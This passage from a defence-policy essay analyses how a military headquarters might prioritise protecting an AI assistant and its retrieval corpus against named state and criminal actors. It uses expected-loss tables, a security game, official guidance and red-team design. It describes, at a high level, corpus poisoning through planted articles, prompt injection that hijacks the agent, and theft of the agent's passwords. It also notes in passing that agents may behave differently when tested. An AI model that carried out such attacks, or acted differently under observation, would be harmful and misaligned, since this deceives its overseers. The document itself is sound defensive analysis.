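| Hostile state hijacks the agent | 20% | 10% | 6 | 0.12 |
| Criminals steal the agent's database password | 90% | 5% | 2 | 0.09 |

Planted articles make up about three-quarters of the total of 1.57, but the defenders should also consider how much work each defence takes before deciding where to start. Suppose that counting origins would take an engineer six months and halve the articles' chance of success, reducing the total by 0.60. Requiring a second person to approve deletions might cut the clerk's chance of success from 80 to 10 per cent, which would reduce the total by only 0.14. But if an engineer could set that up in a week, the reduction per week of work would be about six times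 as large.

Of the numbers in the table, the chance of an attempt depends most on the profile and is the least certain. No attacks on military AI systems are publicly known, so analysts cannot estimate it from past cases. An analyst who gives the clerk a 2 per cent chance of trying could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. At 20 per cent, the clerk's line would rise to 1.60 and move to the top of the table.

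Estimates of an attack's chance of success are somewhat firmer, because researchers have measured how often planted text and injected instructions work, though on other systems. The profile adds information about what the actor can reach and how long it will keep trying.

The headquarters can best judge harm because it knows what it uses the assistant for. It still needs the profile, because harm also depends on what the intruder does. Deleting entries from the index on the morning of the landing would do more damage than only reading it. Harm also grows as staff forget how to work without the assistant. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed an assessment of how AI use affects essential military skills, which would help the headquarters estimate that harm.

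With numbers this uncertain, it is safer to give each line a range and treat lines as tied when their ranges overlap. Tied lines can then be ranked by cost.

### When the attacker adapts

The rule treats the chance of an attempt as fixed, but an attacker who finds the corpus well guarded may turn to the agent. Game theorists model this with a Stackelberg security game, in which the defender commits to a plan and the attacker sees it before choosing the best response. This order of moves fits a headquarters, whose defences stay in place for months while a patient intelligence service probes them.

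In a simple example with invented numbers, the headquarters loses 10 points if its corpus is corrupted and 6 if its agent is hijacked. The defenders have one unit of protection, such as a team's working year. They put a share *c* on the corpus and the rest, 1 − *c*, on the agent. Each share is the chance that the protection stops an attack there, so *c* = 0.7 would stop 70 per cent of attacks on the corpus and 30 per cent on the agent.

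On average, an attack on the corpus then costs 10(1 − *c*). An attack on the agent gets through with probability *c*, so it costs 6*c*. An attacker able to use both routes picks whichever costs the headquarters more. Protecting the corpus better makes the agent a better target, so the defenders do best when the two costs are equal:

10(1 − *c*) = 6*c*, which gives *c* = 10/16 = 0.625

The headquarters' loss is 6 × 0.625 = 3.75. An even split would raise it to 5, because the attacker would choose the corpus. Putting everything on the corpus would raise it to 6, because the attacker would hijack the unprotected agent.

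Now suppose that a share *q* of the attackers can reach only the corpus. They might be propagandists who can publish articles but have no idea how the agent works. The defenders should never let *c* fall below 0.625, since every attacker would then choose the corpus and the loss would exceed 3.75. Above 0.625, the attackers who have a choice go for the agent, and the average loss is

*L* = 10*q*(1 − *c*) + 6(1 − *q*)*c* = 10*q* + (6 − 16*q*)*c*

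If *q* is below 6/16, or 0.375, the bracket is positive, so protecting the corpus more raises the loss and the defenders should stay at 0.625. If *q* is above 0.375, the bracket is negative, so they should protect the corpus fully, which makes the loss 6(1 − *q*).

| Share of attackers limited to the corpus (*q*) | Best share on the corpus (*c*) | Loss | Saved by knowing *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625 | 3.75 | 0 |
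| 0.25 | 0.625 | 3.75 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1.50 | 2.25 |

In this example, profiling helps the defenders only if it changes their decision. Learning that *q* is 0.25 rather than 0.1 would leave the decision the same, but at *q* = 0.5 the profile changes it and cuts the loss by a fifth.

Acting on a wrong profile can increase the loss by more than acting on a correct one would reduce it. Suppose the profile puts *q* at 0.5 and the defenders move all their protection to the corpus, but every attacker can use both routes. The loss is 6, which is 2.25 more than under the balanced plan. If the profile had been correct, the move would have reduced the loss by only 0.75. If those are the only two possibilities, the defenders should act on the profile only when they are more than 75 per cent sure it is correct.

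Knowing which kind of attacker is active now reduces losses more than knowing only the proportion of each kind. If half the attackers can reach only the corpus, and the headquarters learns from a warning which kind it faces this week, it can protect the corpus fully when it faces corpus-only attackers and lose nothing. When it faces the others, it returns to the balanced plan and loses 3.75, so its average loss is 1.875, compared with 3 when it knows only the proportion. This assumes that the defenders can move their protection within days, which is realistic for extra checks on web articles but much less so for new hardware.

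The model is crude because a real attacker sees the defences imperfectly and may want secrets more than damage. But the balanced plan still works fairly well when the loss estimates are wrong. If a hijacked agent really caused a loss of 8, the 0.625 plan would lose 5, while the ideal plan would lose about 4.4.

### Priorities for each actor

The table applies this reasoning to a headquarters like the one in the Kessary example. Where figures are missing, the entries are based on judgement, so the order within each cell matters less than its contents. Each entry is something to protect. "Little-covered topics" means web stories on subjects with few other sources, "flight approvals" means the human check on the agent's requests, and "manual fallback" means a practised way of working without the agent. For states, "war" means a war with that state.

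| Actor | Retrieval system | Agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, peace | 1. Query logs 2. Partner connections 3. Supplier updates | 1. Outgoing channels 2. Stored passwords 3. Tools and standing instructions | Wants to read for years without discovery |
| China, war | 1. Sensor reports 2. Backup computing 3. Partner reports | 1. Flight approvals 2. Manual fallback 3. Text from partners | Plans to hit data, algorithms and computing power together |
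| Russia, peace | 1. Staff logins and phones 2. Query logs 3. Little-covered topics | 1. Outgoing channels 2. Text from partners 3. Stored passwords | Steals accounts and mail, and publishes false text in bulk |
| Russia, war | 1. Staff logins and phones 2. Little-covered topics 3. Sensor reports | 1. Flight approvals 2. Text from partners 3. Outgoing channels | Wants troop locations quickly and may back false text with decoys |
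| Iran, peace | 1. Staff logins and phones 2. Exposed servers 3. Public ship-tracking data | 1. Stored passwords 2. Text from the web 3. Rights to delete | Steals passwords, wipes computers and tracks US ships |
| Iran, war | 1. Backup computing 2. New images and video 3. Copies of the index | 1. Manual fallback 2. Rights to delete 3. Text from the web | Has struck data centres and floods the news with fakes |
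| North Korea, peace | 1. Checks on remote hires 2. Contractors' copies of data 3. Supplier updates | 1. Tools and standing instructions 2. Stored passwords 3. Outgoing channels | Gets its workers hired and tampers with shared software |
| North Korea, war | 1. Checks on remote hires 2. Rights to edit the corpus 3. Copies of the index | 1. Tools and standing instructions 2. Rights to delete 3. Manual fallback | Might use existing access for sabotage |
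| Criminals, peace and war | 1. Exposed servers 2. Contractors' copies of data 3. Copies of the index | 1. Stored passwords 2. Outgoing channels 3. Rights to delete | Take whatever they can sell or hold to ransom |
| Independent hacktivists, peace and war | 1. Exposed servers 2. Altered stories on trusted sites 3. Public replies to false claims | 1. Stored passwords 2. Text from the web 3. Rights to delete | Want attention and use stolen AI keys |
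| Spyware customers, peace and war | 1. Staff logins and phones 2. Photographs of answers 3. Records of who meets where | 1. Alerts sent to phones 2. Flight approvals 3. Outgoing channels | Can reach phones but rarely networks |
| Armed groups, peace and war | 1. Sensor reports 2. Little-covered topics 3. Backup computing | 1. Flight approvals 2. Text from the web 3. Manual fallback | May hold the ground that sensors watch, and can hire websites |
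| Aggrieved staff, peace and war | 1. Rights to edit the corpus 2. Copies of the index 3. Query logs | 1. Tools and standing instructions 2. Rights to delete 3. Stored passwords | Already have access and know what matters |

Stored passwords appear in the peacetime profiles of all four states, and in those of criminals, hacktivists and aggrieved staff. A headquarters should therefore protect the agent's passwords before it finishes any profile. Backup computing beyond the range of enemy missiles, by contrast, is expensive and is a high priority only against China and Iran in wartime.

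China's row changes most when fighting starts, because a false picture of the quay would then harm the headquarters more than the theft of a question put to the system.

Work on some wartime priorities has to start in peacetime, because a military cannot build a second data centre in the week before a landing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly advise AI companies that may one day need the highest levels of protection to plan now for buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks, even if full protection is years away.

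A headquarters that faces several of these actors can weight each row by how likely that actor is to target it. The North Korean wartime row deserves little weight at most headquarters, because it rests on inference about a war that hasn't happened.

### What official guidance asks for

Official advice mostly sets out what to protect without specifying from whom. The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the FBI and cybersecurity agencies from the US, Australia, Britain and New Zealand, partly for defence contractors and owners of national security systems. Its ten practices, which include encryption, regular risk assessments and a signed record of every change to the data, name no attacker. The agencies also acknowledge that a signed history of an image doesn't show whether the image is true.

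A year later, a similar group that also included Canada issued advice on AI agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It sorts risks by type, such as excessive permissions or faulty design, and calls everyone who might exploit them "malicious actors". It advises organisations to base threat models on up-to-date catalogues such as MITRE's ATLAS, but says that intelligence about threats to agents is immature. It also notes that industry reports mostly cover the misuse of AI services and contain little about threats specific to agents, so advice that named actors would have had little evidence behind it.

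The guidance adds that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". That would rule out the Kessary agent, which reads classified reports and drafts requests for drone flights. American policy is moving the other way. The Senate committee's defence bill would have the Pentagon deploy agents across the department "at scale and speed", though it also calls for agent security standards.

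Both sets of advice refer readers to NIST, the US standards institute. NIST's AI framework follows a system through six stages, from planning to monitoring. NIST also publishes guidance on zero trust, a design in which software checks every request afresh, even from inside the network. Defenders can use either approach without knowing who the attacker is.

American law is more mixed. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the annual National Defense Authorization Act, became law in December 2025 and ordered the Pentagon to adopt a security policy for all its AI within 180 days. The section lists types of attack, including prompt injection, model tampering and attacks through suppliers. It also required a report to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026, but did not require the Pentagon to publish it. Lawfare, a website on national security law, describes AI security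 as something Congress and the Pentagon agree on, since Hegseth's definition of responsible AI includes using it "securely".

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) is the closest provision to a profile-led rule. It requires contractor security rules that prioritize the "most highly capable" AI systems likely to interest attackers, "based on risk assessments and threat reporting". The Pentagon must also weigh the benefits of security against how much it would slow AI down. The reference to threat reporting is sensible, but capability is a poor measure of an attacker's interest. In the week before the landing, the Kessary assistant might be the most tempting target in the theatre even if it runs on a modest model.

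Other parts of the act do name opponents. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists a ban on Pentagon use of AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with case-by-case waivers. Another section of the act requires the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states. The ban covers only one route of attack, AI supplied from those countries, so it would not stop an attack through a Russian news site or a North Korean job applicant.

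| Guidance or law | Organised by | Does it name actors? |
|---|---|---|
| NSA and allies on AI data | Practice, and type of data risk | No country in its ten practices |
| Australian Signals Directorate and allies on agents | Type of risk | No |
| NIST on AI risk and zero trust | Stage of a system's life; individual requests | No |
| NDAA 2026, section 1512 | Type of attack | No, though it mentions models from "foreign countries of concern" |
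| NDAA 2026, section 1513 | Risk from theft or tampering | No country, but it considers attackers' interest |
| NDAA 2026, section 1532 | Supplier and its country | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and the company DeepSeek |
| NDAA 2026, section 6601 | Weak points in AI and its supply chain | Hostile states as a group |
| Senate bill for 2027 | Standards for agents, records of incidents | Four states in the preface, none in the AI items |

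The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, concerns human judgement over the use of force. A May subcommittee draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would extend Pentagon policy to AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about the use of force, including many decision-support systems. The draft would also set up a programme to report AI incidents and weaknesses, which could eventually supply the counts of past attacks that the expected-loss rule lacks.

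The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) includes a trial of automated tools for managing the security of AI systems' data. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December, when the act was still a bill.

### Should profiles decide?

Supporters of actor-neutral defence can point out that a stolen password works equally well for a spy and a thief. A defender who limits what the password can do doesn't have to work out which of them stole it, and can't be misled by a false flag. The disputed attacks on French supermarkets show how hard attribution can be. In the security game, if the headquarters relies on a profile and puts all its defences around the corpus, any attacker who can also reach the agent will find the agent unguarded.

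However, zero trust only checks whether a person or program may make a request. It doesn't check whether what they send is true, so it would accept a genuine photograph of wooden decoy cranes. Whether to pay for radar coverage of the quay depends on who holds Kessary and whether they build decoys.

Lists of attack types also reflect the attackers their writers had in mind. Section 1512 names seven AI-specific threats, all of which involve tampering with models or data, stealing them, or tricking models. A physical decoy or a drone strike on a data centre would be hard to place among them. Section 1513 does cover physical security, but a contractor working only from section 1512's list could overlook drone strikes, the one method an enemy state has already used to knock out cloud computing on a large scale.

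Cost is the best argument for profiles. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) draws on seven existing American security regimes to sketch three new ones for AI developers. The regime designed to withstand hostile states offers the most security and places the heaviest burden on companies. Another scales its demands to the sensitivity of the data and the likely impact of a breach. This second regime would be easier to administer at Kessary, but it would give the assistant the same protection all year, even though the assistant's value to an enemy rises sharply before the landing.

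The sensible compromise is to apply the less demanding defences everywhere and use profiles to decide on the more demanding ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take a similar position on AI companies. They think companies can begin on the three lower security levels whatever threats they face, while the upper two, which include shielded rooms and limits on staff travel, would change how an organisation works. A headquarters that imposed those limits without facing a threat that required them would slow its staff for no benefit.

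### Mirror-imaging and stale profiles

Intelligence analysts call the assumption that an opponent will do what they would do in its place "mirror-imaging." Conti, who advocates secret data poisoning, accepts that rivals are working on it too. They may be, but the Chinese plans published so far give more space to decoys, jamming and strikes on computing. An American analyst who started from Conti's article might guard the corpus against planted text but leave the ship-recognition model unprotected against decoys.

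The record of how each entry was reached offers some protection. An analyst can set aside every entry marked "inferred" and check whether the first priority still stands. If it doesn't, the profile may reflect the analyst more than the actor. The headquarters can keep the inferred entries, but it should hesitate to move protection away from other routes because of them.

Profiles also go out of date. A profile of Iran written in January 2026 could have described its hacking accurately and still missed the drones that hit Amazon's data centres on 1 March. Attackers' skills also change faster now. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reports that attackers have built AI models into their operations to scout targets, write tools and sort stolen data, so a description of a group's capabilities can be out of date within months. The aims of a patient espionage service may stay the same for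 years unless war breaks out.

The security game gives a rough idea of how often to review a profile. Suppose a profile is certain to be right when the analyst finishes it, and each year there is a 20 per cent chance that it becomes wrong. After 15 months, the chance that it is still right is 0.8^1.25, or about 76 per cent, barely above the 75 per cent the headquarters needed before acting on it. A real profile is less than certain to be right at the start, so it would need a review sooner. A crisis, a breach at a partner or a new supplier should also prompt a review, even if none is due.

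Keeping profiles current depends on companies and governments sharing what they see. The US law that set up voluntary sharing of cyber threat information expired on 30 January 2026, and the Congressional Research Service reported in April that Congress was still considering its renewal.

### Red teams that play a named actor

A red team attacks its own side's system to find weaknesses. The official guidance on agents recommends such tests but doesn't specify which attacker the team should imitate. A team playing the state that holds Kessary would start with only the access listed in that state's profile, such as a news website and a foothold in a partner's network. It would try to make the commander believe something false about the port, and it would avoid easily detected methods because the real service fears discovery. The headquarters would learn whether this opponent could mislead it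 and how long its staff took to notice.

Material for a red team playing China is fairly easy to find. Defense One lists Chinese companies that sell camouflage, devices that imitate radar signals, and software that automatically builds test cases to fool AI models. It recommends giving the units that play the enemy in American exercises AI-enabled reconnaissance and deception kits, and including real and fake targets in every major exercise. The waivers in the 2026 defence act cover research and evaluation, so a red team could presumably get permission to practise on a Chinese model, as a PLA unit might.

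The team would have to improvise attacks on the AI itself, because the 2025 inventory of ATLAS lists no attacker groups. Officers asked to invent China's methods may use their own, which reintroduces mirror-imaging. At least one member of the team should read the opponent's military writing in the original language.

The team can also follow its profile too closely. If it uses only methods that the actor has already used, it won't test the headquarters against newer ones. A second team, free to use any route, would help to correct this. If that team got in through a contractor's test server that no profile mentions, the defenders should fix the server, but they shouldn't add the method to China's profile, because their own colleagues thought of it.

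The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that AI agents may behave differently during a test. A red team's documents should therefore look like ordinary work, and the agent should receive no hint of the exercise.

Failed attacks give limited reassurance. If a team makes 20 independent attempts to hijack the agent and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, because an attack that succeeds that often would still fail 20 times in a row about one time in 20. The team would need roughly 300 attempts, all failing, to lower that figure to 1 per cent. Few headquarters could stage that many exercises by hand, so the team would need to automate the routine attempts and use its people for long deceptions, in which an opponent spends months earning the staff's trust.
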